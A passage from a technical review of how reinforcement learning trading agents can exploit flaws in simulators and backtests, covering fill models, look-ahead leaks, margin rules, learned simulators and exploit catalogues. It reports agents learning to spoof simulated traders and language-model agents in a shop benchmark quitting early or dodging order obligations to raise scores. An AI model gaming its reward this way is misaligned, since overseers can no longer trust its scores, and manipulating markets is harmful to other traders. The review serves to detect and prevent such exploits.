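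The exponential model is the most informative case, because the strategy was profitable under it even though it produced too few fills. Reducing the number of fills is therefore not enough if they still come at the wrong times. The test kept the market data and the strategy fixed, so the differences in profit come from the fill models. But it shows only how much each model overstates the profit of a simple rule, not how a learning agent would respond to that overstatement. DeLise also fitted the models to the same day's data used to compare them, and reports the profits only in charts.

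### Why learning makes the error larger

In an invented example, a market maker gets 1,000 fills, each half a tick better than the mid price. A simulator that ignores adverse price moves records a gain of 500 ticks. If the price moves an average of 0.7 ticks against the market maker after each fill, the true result is 500 minus 700, a loss of 200 ticks.

Suppose these fills came from two stocks, and the market maker split its time equally between them. The calm stock supplied 400 fills, each followed by an adverse move of 0.1 ticks on average. The jumpy stock supplied 600 fills, each followed by an adverse move of 1.1 ticks on average. An agent trained in the faulty simulator earns a simulated half a tick per fill in either stock, so it learns to spend all its time in the jumpy one, where fills are more frequent. It gets 1,200 fills and a simulated profit of 600 ticks, but its true result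 is a loss of 720 ticks. The gap between simulated and true profit has grown from 700 ticks to 1,320, although the fill model has not changed.

If the simulator had included adverse moves, the agent would have learned to quote only the calm stock, for 800 fills and a profit of 320 ticks. The flaw therefore inflates the score and also reverses the ranking of the two stocks, and further training makes the agent choose the wrong one more consistently. The same can happen within a single stock, since an agent that observes volatility or the state of the book can learn to post orders when the simulator overstates profit the most.

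Lalor and Swishchuk ran the closest experiment with learning agents. They trained a market maker with Soft Actor-Critic, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, in two versions of a simulated market. In one, arriving market orders had a 20% chance of filling the agent's posted orders. The other also filled a posted order whenever the price moved against it. The price started at 50, the spread was 0.01, and the agent could hold at most five units, long or short. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes and was then tested on 200 new ones.

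The total reward per training episode was mostly positive without adverse fills but stayed mostly negative with them. Lalor and Swishchuk report better results for both versions in the test episodes, though they describe the rewards with adverse fills as less negative rather than as profits. The agents learned to keep their holdings within one unit of zero, which limits their losses when the price moves against them.

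The experiment shows that the fill model can determine whether a learned market maker appears profitable. Lalor and Swishchuk do not report evaluating either policy in the other market, so the experiment is not a paired test and does not measure exploitation. They also present the results only as histograms, without averages.

The corrected market is also flawed, because its price can change by any fraction of a cent and any fall fills a posted bid. A bid therefore faces an adverse fill in about half of all time steps, far more often than in a market where the price usually stays the same and then jumps by a whole tick. Lalor and Swishchuk acknowledge that their price ignores ticks. The extra adverse fills may explain part of the reported difference.

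### Missing market impact in historical replay

Even a perfect fill model would not capture how other traders respond to the agent's orders. Spooner and Savani acknowledged that their agent could not affect the recorded market, but they judged the missing impact negligible because the agent's orders were small compared with the total amount traded.

This defence is reasonable for an agent that posts a few small orders and has a cap on its holdings, as theirs had. It is weaker for an agent that trades often. An order for 10 shares may be trivial, but one such purchase every second adds up to 36,000 shares in an hour. Comparing an order with the day's total volume is also misleading when few shares are on offer at the best price, because even a small order may then move the price. Vyetrenko and Xu note that researchers usually assume both that aggressive orders are small and that enough time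 passes between them. Training gives the agent no reason to respect either assumption, because a replay simulator does not penalise the agent for violating it.

Posted orders can also matter before they trade. Cheridito and Weiss simulated three markets. The first contained only noise traders, who place orders at random. The second added "tactical" traders, who buy when the book holds more bids than asks and sell when it holds more asks. The third also added "strategic" traders, who follow a smoothed version of the same signal and so keep trading in one direction for longer.

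In each market, Cheridito and Weiss ran a fixed rule that splits its orders equally between the best bid and the best ask. They compared the price of each fill with the mid price 30 seconds later. The average gain per fill, in ticks, was as follows:

| Simulated traders | 2 lots posted | 20 lots posted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Noise | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Noise and tactical | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Noise, tactical and strategic | 0.23 | −0.06 |

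Each figure averages 10,000 fills with a standard deviation of about one tick, so sampling error is probably around 0.01 ticks. The larger orders earned more per fill among noise traders but less among traders who respond to the book, and in the third market they lost money. An agent trained only among noise traders could therefore learn to post orders that are too large.

This comparison resembles a paired test because Cheridito and Weiss placed orders by the same fixed rules in all three markets. They chose fixed rules because a learning agent would adapt to each market and make the results harder to compare. But adding traders also adds orders, so the markets differ in more than their response to the agent. The result shows that small order size matters when other traders react, but not how small an order must be in a particular real market.

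Vyetrenko and Xu tried to make replay respond to the agent's trades. Their agent has to complete a large order and chooses between waiting with limit orders and trading immediately. When it trades immediately, the simulator divides the volume available at the best price by the size of the agent's order. If the ratio is above a threshold, the replay continues unchanged. Otherwise, the simulator skips ahead in the recording to the next moment when somebody traded in the agent's direction or the price moved against the agent. With a threshold of 5, for instance, an order for 10 contracts would trigger a skip if 30 were available but not if 80 were.

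They chose the threshold and the assumptions about cancellations and delays that brought an existing execution strategy's simulated costs closest to the distribution of its actual costs in real trading. In the resulting simulator, the learned agent's costs were 32% lower than that strategy's, but their standard deviation was 27% higher.

Calibration to real trades gives the simulator some support, but only for the way the benchmark traded. If an agent learns to trade differently, its simulated costs may be unchecked. The simulator assumes that joining the queue with a limit order has no market impact, which should push agents towards limit orders. When Vyetrenko and Xu trained the agent without any risk aversion, it used only limit orders. They explain that limit orders avoid paying the spread. This saving is real, but the missing impact would favour the same choice, so the result fits both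 a sensible policy and the exploitation of an artifact. Scoring the policy again with some impact added to posted orders would help to separate these explanations, but Vyetrenko and Xu do not report such a test.

### Reaction times

A simulator can also let the agent react unrealistically fast. If a market maker can withdraw its bid just before every price fall, it never suffers an adverse fill. DeLise finds this assumption in a 2018 market-making model by Cartea, Jaimungal and Ricci, where the agent adjusts its quotes continuously and the price can never pass through them. In practice, a trader needs time to receive data, compute a decision and send an order to the exchange.

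Two studies from 2020 examined how much such delays matter in simulated markets. In *Fools Rush In*, Hanifan and Cartlidge measured how long several well-known trading algorithms take to compute their orders and built those times into the simulation. The Adaptive-Aggressive algorithm, until recently regarded as the strongest published strategy, lost to Shaver, a simple rule that improves on the best current bid or ask by one tick, although speed did not always help.

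In *Which Trading Agent is Best?*, Rollins and Cliff ranked several trading algorithms in a simulator that gives the traders turns in sequence. The ranking changed when they rebuilt the simulator so that the traders ran in parallel and slower ones were liable to act on outdated prices.

Both studies compared the same algorithms in simulations that treated time differently, so they provide direct evidence that a timing artifact can change which strategy looks best. The algorithms were not reinforcement learning agents, and the studies did not test whether training leads an agent to exploit unlimited thinking time. Still, if an agent's neural network takes ten milliseconds to choose an action and the simulator ignores that delay, any profit from reacting within those ten milliseconds is false.

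The safeguard is to delay the agent's orders. Vyetrenko and Xu draw these delays, which vary with the time of day, from historical records. They selected this setting together with the others by matching the benchmark's costs, so its separate effect is unknown. Delays may hardly matter for agents that act slowly.

### Order books that respond to the agent

In a reactive simulator, the agent's orders can change later market activity. Some reactive simulators use programmed traders, as in the markets that Balch and colleagues ran in the open-source simulator ABIDES. Another kind is the queue-reactive model, which Huang, Lehalle and Rosenbaum introduced in 2015. In this model, the rates at which limit orders, market orders and cancellations arrive at each price depend on the length of the queue there, and no individual traders are simulated. An agent that shortens a queue therefore changes the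 flow of later orders.

Espana, Hafsi and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models*, trained an agent to buy 25 units within ten minutes. Every 25 seconds it could buy nothing, half the volume at the best ask, or all of it. The order rates came from an earlier calibration to France Télécom shares from 2010 to 2012. The agent trained for about 500,000 episodes. In 20,000 test episodes, it paid an average of 1.0 tick per unit above the starting mid price. Spreading the purchases evenly over time cost about 1.5 ticks, and the best fixed rule cost about 1.4.

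Part of the opportunity comes from how simulated prices recover. When a trader buys the whole best ask, the lowest offer disappears and the mid price jumps. The model then moves its underlying reference price up by a tick with probability 0.7 and, if it does, redraws the entire book around the new price with probability 0.85. On average, the purchase raises the mid price by 0.80 ticks, and the next event lowers it by about 0.10. Prices continue to recover afterwards, so the trader benefits from waiting between large purchases. When a trader buys only half of the best ask, the price tends to drift upwards instead.

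Real prices often recover somewhat after a large trade, so this behaviour is not obviously an artifact. But its details depend on two numbers that the designer must estimate. Under Espana and colleagues' approximate formula, the next price move after a purchase would on average be up instead of down if the probability of redrawing the book were below about 0.57 rather than 0.85. An agent can learn the timing of the simulated recovery very precisely, whether or not real prices recover with the same timing.

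The agent's results improved as it saw more of the simulated book. When it saw only the time, its remaining order and the best ask price, it did slightly worse than a strategy of spreading purchases evenly. It beat that strategy once Espana and colleagues added the volume at the best ask, and improved again when they added the volume at the best bid. Letting it buy half the volume at the ask reduced its costs further. Each addition let the agent use more of the regularities in the simulated order flow. Using them lowers the simulated cost whether or not they exist in the real market, so a lower cost is not enough to distinguish skill from exploitation of the simulator.

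Espana and colleagues also tested the trained policy, without retraining, in markets with other values of the two probabilities, from 0.5 to 1. It still beat the best fixed benchmark, by up to 27%. This has the form of a paired test, and it shows that the advantage does not depend on one exact setting. But every test market used the same model and order rates, and in nearly all of them prices eventually recovered after a large purchase. If that recovery is too strong or too regular, the test markets share the flaw. A more demanding test would run the policy in a different kind of reactive simulator, though a worse result there could be due to any of the differences between the two simulators.

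### Profits from fooling simulated traders

Once a simulated market reacts, the agent can profit from provoking a reaction. The tactical traders of Cheridito and Weiss show how easily this can happen. They respond to the imbalance

$$I = \frac{V_b - V_a}{V_b + V_a},$$

where $V_b$ and $V_a$ are the volumes of bids and asks, with less weight on orders further from the best price. When $I$ is positive, tactical traders send market orders to buy at a rate proportional to it. Suppose the weighted volume is 40 on each side, so $I$ is zero. An agent that wants to sell adds bids with a weighted volume of 40, which raises $I$ to one third. Tactical traders now start buying, and the agent sells to them at the ask. It then cancels its bids. Cheridito and Weiss designed these traders to make market making harder, not to study manipulation, but an agent free to post and cancel orders has an incentive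 to discover the trick.

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, placed a reinforcement learning agent in a market of programmed traders and rewarded it only for profit. The agent discovered on its own that spoofing was its best strategy. Mizuta (2020), in *Can an AI perform market manipulation at its own discretion?*, used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most successful of many candidate strategies. It also arrived at market manipulation in an artificial market, although nobody had programmed it to do so. These studies are among the clearest demonstrations that learning can find a profitable way to influence simulated traders, but they do not by themselves establish that the profit is an artifact of the simulator.

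Spoofing can fool real traders too, but they may learn to ignore bids that keep disappearing, and may trade against them before the spoofer can cancel. A programmed trader typically keeps applying the same formula however often it loses money. Real spoofers also risk prosecution, which simulated profit does not take into account.

To tell a simulator artifact from manipulation that would work in a real market, a researcher could hold the learned policy fixed and change the simulated traders. The researcher could first set the traders' response to order-book imbalance to the strength estimated from real order data. Any profit that disappears came from traders who were too easy to fool. The researcher could then let the traders learn from their losses, and make the agent's misleading orders as likely to trade as similar orders in a real market. Any profit that survives all these changes probably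 comes from manipulation that would also work outside the simulator. The response to real orders is difficult to estimate because large bids often appear when the price is about to rise anyway, and placing misleading orders to measure it would typically be illegal.

A policy that depends on deception fails the true objective whether it exploits a simulator artifact or would also work on real people, but the two cases need different safeguards. Better calibration of the simulated traders can remove an artifact but not manipulation that works on real people, which an agent might even learn more effectively in a more faithful simulator. Preventing that manipulation requires changing the reward or the agent's permitted actions. Byrd trained a second model to recognise sequences of orders that looked like spoofing, and used its output to alter the agent's rewards and choice of actions. The agent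 avoided spoofing and stayed profitable, though it earned less than it would have by spoofing.

### Realism metrics

Researchers usually check an order-book simulator by comparing its output with market data, using measures such as the distribution of returns, the size of the spread, the time between orders or the volume at each price. *Get Real*, a 2019 study by Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues, gathered such measures from the literature, applied them to real and simulated markets, and found significant discrepancies. These metrics can expose a bad simulator quickly and don't require a trained agent. However, they measure how closely the simulator matches market data and are not paired tests of whether a policy exploits a flaw.

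A simulator can match a statistic and still produce false profits. DeLise set the average waiting time between fills in the exponential fill model to 11.9 seconds, to match the live simulation. But the live simulation had more very short and very long waits than an exponential distribution predicts, and the model ignored the price move that accompanied each fill. A metric for the price move after a fill would have been more useful, because that move directly affects the market maker's profit.

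Averages can also hide errors that an agent learns to exploit. If a simulator is wrong in one second out of a thousand, most summary statistics will barely change, but an agent may learn to trade only in that second. Metrics are more informative when researchers compute them for the times and order sizes that the trained policy chooses. For a market maker, researchers could compare how often its simulated orders fill, and how the price moves afterwards, with records of real orders posted in similar conditions. Such records generally belong to trading firms, and they are sparse wherever the agent has learned to do something the firm's own traders never did.

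## Experiments with backtests: timing, cost and accounting errors

The code around the market determines what the agent observes, when its orders trade, which costs it pays and how much its account is worth. Better fill models and reactive traders do not fix mistakes in this code. The mistakes are easiest to see in backtests, which run a strategy over recorded prices. Agents that trade hourly or daily usually learn from bars, which summarize the trading in each interval by its first price (the open), highest and lowest prices, last price (the close) and volume.

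### Trading at a price from the past

Suppose a share price rises or falls by 1% every trading day, at random, and opens each morning at the previous close. The simulator gives the agent the day's complete price bar, including the close, and then executes its order at that day's open. The agent learns to buy whenever the close is above the open and to sell short (sell borrowed shares and buy them back later) whenever it is below. It exits each position at the close and earns 1% every day. Over 250 days, about a year of trading, reinvested gains multiply its money by $1.01^{250}$, or about 12.

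A correct simulator would fill the order at the next open, after which the price is equally likely to rise or fall, so the expected profit before costs is zero. The error may be a single wrong index in the code. The same error affects held-out days, so testing on them does not reveal it. A paired test does, because correcting the order's timing removes all of the policy's expected profit.

Winning every day would make any researcher suspicious, but a rarer leak might not. If the same mistake affected one day in twenty and the agent traded at random on the others, it would gain an average of 0.05% a day, or about 13% a year. The standard deviation would still be about 1% a day, so the agent would appear to have a respectable strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.8, the same as in the first section's example.

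Trading at the close the agent has just observed is a milder version of the error. It does no harm in the random market above, but it can when there is a spread. Suppose a share is worth a steady $50.00, and the last trade of the day is at either the bid of $49.95 or the ask of $50.05. An agent that buys at the low closes and sells at the high ones makes 10 cents a share in the backtest. In a real market, it would lose 10 cents a share because it would buy at the ask and sell at the bid.

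News adds another timing problem, because a headline published after the close can carry the same date as the closing price. Jackson Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a fixed rule on US stock news from 2026. The rule bought a stock for one day after a headline about better-than-expected results or a raised outlook, and sold short after the opposite news. When headlines were matched to prices by date and trades ran from close to close, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade over 444 trades. When headlines were released at their publication time and trades started at the next open, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade over 458 trades. On the 178 headlines published after the close, the rule earned 103.0 basis points per trade under the first method and lost 8.3 under the second.

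This comparison measures how much false profit a common shortcut can create, but it changes the news release time and the trading price together, so it does not separate their effects. *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a test of financial agents, cites a study that switches one backtest convention at a time. The rule was also fixed in advance, whereas a learning agent could create more false profit by concentrating on companies that publish their news in the evening.

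The safeguard is to fix the order of events inside the simulator. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (Saidd, 2026) does this for currency trading with hourly bars. The agent observes the close of one bar and chooses an action, the order trades at the open of the next bar, and the simulator values the account at that bar's close. This rules out the error in the random-market example. All of the paper's experiments keep this order, so they do not measure how much false profit it prevents.

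### Future data in the inputs and the reward

An agent can also look ahead through its inputs. *Deep Policy Gradient Methods in Commodity Markets* (2023) warns that a machine-learning model "will enthusiastically grab any lookahead" and then fail in live trading. Scaling can easily let future data in. Neural networks learn better when their inputs have similar sizes, so a programmer may subtract the lowest price in the dataset from every price and divide by the range. An input of 1 then means the price will never go higher in this dataset, and 0 means it will never go lower, so the agent only has to sell at 1 and buy at 0 to make a profit.

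The remedy is to compute the scale from data available at the time, or from an earlier period. Saidd estimates it from the training period alone. This prevents look-ahead in a later test period, but Saidd reports results only for the training period, where the scale applied to an early bar still depends on later bars.

Future data can distort the reward even if the agent never sees them. Zhu and Cai include this error in their list of simulator shortcuts. Suppose a programmer divides each day's profit by the following week's volatility. A position gains 1% before calm weeks, when volatility is 0.5%, and equally often loses 1% before turbulent weeks, when volatility is 2%. Its average profit is zero, but the scaled gains are 2 and the scaled losses are 0.5, so the average reward is 0.75 and the agent learns to take the position.

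The choice of assets can also leak information. *Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (2008) reports a surprisingly large bias when researchers test strategies on stocks that belong to an index at the end of the test period, since those are the companies that did well. Jackson Wang discloses this problem in a benchmark Wang built. Its 56 large companies, held in equal amounts, returned 40.1% in 2020, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 17.2%.

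As a simple check, the 2008 study suggests running random strategies that otherwise resemble the one under test. If random choices from the dataset beat the index, so will almost any policy trained on it. But this check would miss the leaked close in the random 1% market, because a trader who ignores the leak and picks a direction by coin toss earns nothing on average, even in the faulty simulator.

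Programmers can also restrict what the agent observes. Wen-Ting Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Execution under Dynamic Fees in a Closed-Loop DEX Simulator*, trained agents to buy a crypto-asset on a decentralised exchange. Instead of using an order book, traders on such an exchange buy from a pool of two assets, and a formula sets the price from the amounts in the pool. Wang keeps a whitelist of fields the agent may observe. If a programmer adds a field, an automated test fails until somebody has reviewed it for future information. The whitelist contains only names, so it cannot detect a permitted field with a wrong value, such as a price scaled with next year's maximum.

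Other systems check dates instead. *CLQT* (2026), a benchmark for language models that manage portfolios, blocks all data with a timestamp later than the decision. This works only if the timestamps are accurate. When a timestamp is uncertain, Jackson Wang therefore assumes the news came out later, for example by treating a headline with a date but no time as published at the end of that day. The agent may miss some information that was really available, but it can't profit from seeing news before its release.

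### Financing, margin and liquidation

A trader who borrows to hold a larger position pays interest on the loan and must keep enough of their own money, called margin, in the account. If losses use up too much of the margin, the broker sells the position, which is called liquidation. A simulator that leaves out these rules makes borrowing look better than it is.

Suppose a trader with $100,000 holds $3 million of euros, and the euro falls by 4% and then rises by 6%. Without margin rules, the position ends 1.76% higher and the trader makes $52,800. If the broker liquidates the position when the account is down to $25,000, the trader is closed out after a 2.5% fall, loses $75,000 and misses the recovery. An agent trained without liquidation would learn to hold large losing positions until the price recovered, and this would look like an excellent strategy in a dataset where prices usually recovered.

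Ending the episode when the account is empty only partly solves the problem. Suppose an account holds $100 and has a position that will gain or lose $300 with equal probability. If the simulator deducts only the $100 in the account after a loss, the average result is a profit of $100. A trader who owes the remaining $200 breaks even on average. The false profit grows with the size of the position, so training favours the largest position the simulator allows.

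Zhu and Cai describe similar gaps for perpetual futures, crypto contracts that have no expiry date. One side of the contract regularly pays the other a funding fee, which keeps the contract's price close to that of the asset. They write the profit on a position of $q$ units as

$$q(P_{t+1}-P_t) \;-\; q P_t f_t \;-\; C_t \;-\; L_t,$$

where $P_t$ is the price, $f_t$ the funding rate, $C_t$ the trading costs and $L_t$ the loss from liquidation. An agent that holds the asset at a funding rate of 0.01% every eight hours pays about 11% of its position a year. At five times its own capital, that is 55% of the capital. Zhu and Cai also point out that liquidation depends on an official reference price, so a backtest that uses only the last traded price can show a profit on an account that would not have survived.

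Saidd's currency simulator covers most of these items. The agent pays the spread, a commission and a fixed allowance for slippage on each trade. It also pays or earns interest on positions held overnight, tripled on Wednesdays. It may borrow up to 30 times its capital. The simulator liquidates accounts that fall below a threshold and skips any trade the account cannot support. In a benchmark run, a random policy made 13,728 trades and lost 34.6% of its capital, while buying and holding lost about 1%. Random trades have no edge, so most of that loss must come from costs. A random trader is therefore an easy test for missing costs, although it did not help detect the leaked close.

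### Unfinished trades at the end of an episode

The agent may still hold unsold shares when an episode ends. If the simulator values them at the mid price, the agent avoids the cost of selling them. In the first section's example, the agent lost $100 against the mid price by selling 200 of its shares into the book, and under this rule it would lose nothing by keeping them. If the price has no drift and the simulator doesn't penalize risk, the best simulated policy is to sell nothing.

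A penalty for unsold shares removes this incentive only if it exceeds the cost of selling them. Forcing the agent to complete the order is safer, because the agent then pays the simulated price of finishing. Wen-Ting Wang used both methods with agents that had to buy 50 units in 50 one-minute steps. In training, the agents paid a penalty of 2% of the starting value of any units they had not bought. In the final tests, every policy had to buy the remaining units immediately and pay the fees.

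The main learned policy bought 97.6% of its order on average when it was free to stop short. In a paired test, Wang scored the same policy under forced completion, and its cost fell slightly, from 85.9 to 84.9 basis points of the order's value. Its results therefore did not come from leaving orders incomplete.

A simpler learning algorithm in the same study did stop trading altogether, but for a different reason. Its value estimates for all actions started at zero. Each purchase had a cost that pushed its estimate below zero, while waiting had no immediate cost and its estimate was based on the optimistic estimates of later steps. The agent therefore waited indefinitely, although the penalty for this was two to three times the cost of completing the order. It was losing reward, even though its behaviour looks like exploitation of a lenient rule.

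### Splitting the reward and the profit into parts

A single reward number doesn't show how an agent earned it. Saidd splits the reward into eleven components, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds them up. Profit after costs has a weight of 1. Another component is a small bonus for keeping profitable positions open. The other nine are penalties for volatility, drawdown (the fall from the account's previous peak), trading costs, overtrading, adding to winning positions, adding to losing ones, heavy borrowing, liquidation and forbidden actions. The simulator records every component at every step, and whether a cap limited the total reward. A researcher can then see, for example, that an agent gets most of its reward from the holding bonus.

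Saidd trained seven agents on euro–dollar prices from 2022 to 2024, starting with profit alone and adding components in stages. Performance did not improve steadily:

| Reward variant | Return (%) | Sharpe ratio | Largest drawdown (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (profit only) | 27.8 | 0.41 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 0.24 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 41.2 | 0.64 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 43.2 | 0.69 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 41.7 | 0.59 | 4.1 |
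| 6 | 24.6 | 0.41 | 7.7 |
| 7 (all components) | 57.1 | 0.77 | 2.3 |

Saidd concludes that the components interact. In a separate comparison, cutting the agent's ten possible actions to three lowered the return to 33.2% but raised the Sharpe ratio to 2.43. But each variant used only one random seed, and every result comes from the training data, so chance and overfitting could explain much of the pattern.

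The published figures also conflict. Saidd gives the best agent's Sortino ratio as 1.117 in one table and 4.771 in another. This ratio is similar to the Sharpe ratio but counts only downward volatility. Dividing the agent's reported annual return of 14.8% by its reported volatility of 4.1% gives about 3.6, but the reported Sharpe ratio is 0.77. The same calculation does reproduce the Sharpe ratio reported for buying and holding.

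Splitting the reward has a more basic limit, since a log of components cannot reveal a flaw inside one of them. In the random 1% market, the log would correctly show that the agent earned all its reward from profit. Wen-Ting Wang splits the profit itself, or in this case the cost of the purchase:

$$\text{total cost} = \text{price drift} + \text{slippage} + \text{exchange fees} + \text{network fees} + \text{cost of finishing}.$$

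Slippage is the extra amount the agent pays because its own order moves the pool's price. A regression test, rerun after code changes, checks that the parts add up exactly to the total for different policies, random seeds and completion rules. The test would fail if an update charged a fee twice or lost track of a purchase. But it accepts any trade with consistent bookkeeping. For example, it would pass if the simulator let the agent buy a share at a past price of $100 and sell it at $101, because the recorded profit would be exactly $1.

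The split also helps check where a learned advantage comes from. Wang's main agent beat its strongest tuned competitor by 11.1 basis points on slippage, 4.3 on exchange fees, 2.1 on network fees and 1.2 on drift, but did 4.9 worse on the penalty for unfinished orders. If the advantage had come mainly from that penalty, the obvious concern would have been that the agent was exploiting the end-of-episode rule.

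### A learned advantage under closer inspection

Wang first trained agents on recorded data from four settings and gave up. Audits planned in advance traced each apparent gain to an artifact. Wang does not describe the individual artifacts or their size, but this is a rare direct report of artifacts behind trading agents' apparent success.

In the simulator that replaced the recordings, two pools adjusted their fees as prices and holdings changed, and simulated traders responded to the agent's purchases. Wang compared the learned policy, a small neural network that estimates the value of each action, with a rule that weighs the cost of buying now against the cost of waiting. On 1,000 held-out simulated orders, the rule paid 100.6 basis points above the starting price and the learned policy paid 85.7. Planning further ahead did not improve on the rule. A two-step planner paid 10.8 basis points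 more than the rule, a three-step planner paid 1.6 more, and a planner that sampled random futures paid about the same. A search given the future in advance paid 78.2 basis points above the starting price.

Comparing the network with the planners makes it less likely that it merely beat a weak opponent, but doesn't establish that its advantage would exist on a real exchange. With constant fees, a retrained network had no measurable advantage over the rule (the difference was 0.4 basis points in the rule's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 3.6). The advantage therefore came mostly from timing the changes in fees, which followed a formula Wang chose. For this reason, Wang makes no claim about real profits.

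The network's advantage over the rule also depended on who trades first within each minute. The network had learned in a version where its order always went ahead of the other traders. When Wang tested it without retraining in a version where the others went first, its advantage fell from 13.6 to 4.1 basis points. Most of what it had learned was therefore specific to the timing assumption. After retraining with the others going first, the advantage was back at 13.3 basis points, so the opportunity itself did not depend on going first.

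### A catalogue of exploits

The most systematic work on known exploits uses a simulated shop rather than a simulated market. In *StoreBench* (2026), by Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, language models run an online clothes shop for 30 to 365 simulated days. Growth in the shop's assets makes up 70% of the score, prompt shipping and refunds 20%, and attendance 10%.

Raghuvanshi and colleagues audited 756 early trials and searched the code for loopholes. They listed seven exploits and two bugs that punished honest behaviour. The attendance score, for instance, counted only the periods an agent had played, so an agent that quit after 5 of 60 periods got full marks. Open orders disappeared without a fine when the episode ended, and in 478 trials the agent escaped at least five obligations this way. Refunding a sale before the customer's payment had arrived created money that the shop could spend.

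For each exploit in the catalogue, Raghuvanshi and colleagues changed the simulator and added a test that attempts it after every code change. They also wrote an "exploiter", a scripted policy that tries them all. A new version of a task passes only if the exploiter scores below the honest trading policies. After the repairs, the exploiter averaged 0.04, while the honest policies averaged between 0.46 and 0.76.

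The catalogue is meant to record how much each exploit earned before it was fixed, but several published entries give no figure. The counts also measure only how often an agent benefited from a flaw, not whether it had learned to use it. For example, an agent with a backlog of orders on the last day benefited from the free cancellations whether or not it had planned to.

The method would transfer easily to trading, because many trading errors have a scripted exploit with a known correct result. A designer could begin with the examples in this section:

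| Error | Scripted trader | Result in a correct simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Trading at an earlier price | Follows the day's direction in the random 1% market | Zero on average, less costs |
| Free borrowing | Borrows to hold a share whose price never changes | Loses the interest |
| No liquidation | Holds $3 million on $100,000 through the 4% fall | Loses about $75,000 |
| Forgiven debt | Bets three times the account on a sudden price jump | Zero on average, less costs |
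| Generous final valuation | Buys in the last step and keeps the shares | Loses the cost of buying and selling |

The tests with random prices need long runs. Over 250 days, the average daily return in the 1% market has a standard error of 0.06%, which is too large to detect the leak that affected one day in twenty. Over 10,000 days, the standard error falls to 0.01%, and the leak's effect is five times that. A trading exploiter could then combine all five tricks, and the designer would reject any version of the simulator in which the exploiter earned more than a trader who does nothing.

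A literature search found no trading simulator with a published catalogue of this kind. The search may have missed one, and trading firms may keep theirs private. Wen-Ting Wang's regression tests come closest, but they check observations and accounts rather than replay known exploits.

### Errors that are not on the list

These safeguards reliably stop known errors, provided that the tests run whenever the code changes, but they do not protect against errors that nobody has thought of. Some tests catch a wider range of errors. Jackson Wang replays an agent's recorded decisions in three copies of the market in which random data replace every price and headline after a chosen day. Everything the agent saw up to that day must stay byte-for-byte identical. If anything differs, future data have leaked in, so the test can detect a leak without anyone having to guess its route beforehand. The same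 test would work for a trained policy and would catch the faulty scaling described earlier.

Wang checked the test by planting 48 leaks of four kinds. It caught all of them when the random data began right after a day when the agent made a decision. When the random data began at fixed points in the period, the test missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data, because the agents made decisions only every fifth day. The test would also miss the error in the random 1% market, because the agent there sees only prices that already exist and the error is in the price at which it trades.

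*CLQT* includes other probes, such as planted fake documents that should never reach the agent, but its reported trial did not use them. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) argues that detectors of this kind "certify nothing by their silence". It proves that no general procedure can decide whether a backtest is free of look-ahead if the time at which data become available can depend on the data themselves. A search can eventually find any leak that exists, but it cannot always establish that there is none. The proof does not rule out guarantees for simpler programs in which those times are fixed in advance.

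A designer can also use an optimiser to look for errors. Raghuvanshi and colleagues ran 300 episodes of random search and 300 of gradual improvement on one repaired task. The best scores were 0.21 and 0.40 respectively, well below the 0.72 needed to pass. They then trained a language model for 1,080 episodes on other tasks, and its score on the main tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.37, mainly because it shipped more orders on time and handled more returns. In trading, a designer can run a sharper version of this test by training the agent on random prices, which no strategy can legitimately predict. If the agent still makes a reliable profit, the simulator has an error, listed or not. If it doesn't, it may have failed to find an error that exists. The test also cannot expose a wrong timestamp in the recorded data, because it uses artificial prices.

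## Experiments with learned market simulators

A programmer who finds a wrong index or a missing fee in a hand-coded simulator can correct the line of code, but a learned simulator's errors lie in the fitted weights of a neural network, where nobody can list them. Developers often train such a network to minimise the mean squared error, the average squared difference between its predictions and the recorded data. This keeps the typical error small, but an agent can still seek out the errors that increase its reward.

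Suppose a simulator quotes prices for 100 options. Each price is wrong by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 cent, and the error disappears a minute later. Buying and then selling an option costs 2 cents. The average error is about 0.8 cents in either direction, so an agent that knew every error would still lose about 1.2 cents on average by trading an option picked at random. But the largest of the 100 errors is about 2.7 cents on average, so by trading only that option, the agent makes about 0.7 cents a minute purely from the simulator's errors.

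A deterministic network makes the same errors whenever it is given the same inputs, so an agent can learn where they are. Training the network to minimise mean squared error does not prioritise removing the errors an agent could profit from, because the loss depends only on the size of each error.

### Impossible option prices

Options are a convenient place to study such errors, because some sets of option prices would hand out free money whatever happened to the share. Take three calls on one share that expire on the same day, with strikes of \$90, \$100 and \$110. A trader buys one call at each outer strike and sells two at the middle one. This combination pays \$10 if the share ends at \$100, less if it ends elsewhere between \$90 and \$110, and nothing outside that range. It never costs the trader anything at expiry, so its price cannot sensibly be negative:

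$$C(90) - 2\,C(100) + C(110) \ge 0,$$

where $C$ is the price of the call with that strike. Traders call this the butterfly condition. Calls must also get no more expensive as the strike rises. Under the calendar condition, a call with longer to run must cost at least as much as a shorter one (ignoring interest and dividends).

In the preprint *Law-Strength Frontiers and a No-Free-Lunch Result for Law-Seeking Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang (2025) asks whether trading agents exploit a simulator that breaks these conditions. Zhang describes each option by its total variance, which is the square of the volatility implied by its price under the Black–Scholes formula, multiplied by the time to expiry. A grid of these values across strikes and expiry dates is one way to represent a volatility surface. The surfaces that satisfy the conditions form the allowed set.

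Zhang writes the conditions as linear limits on total variance. These limits only approximate the butterfly condition, because option prices are not linear in variance. Total variance that rises in a steep enough straight line across strikes can meet the limits and still allow arbitrage.

A generator produces synthetic surfaces from a model with random volatility and jumps, then moves each one to the nearest point in the allowed set. A recurrent neural network learns to predict the next surface from the previous ones by minimising the mean squared error. Its training loss has no penalty for surfaces outside the allowed set, and the trading agents train only in the market the network simulates.

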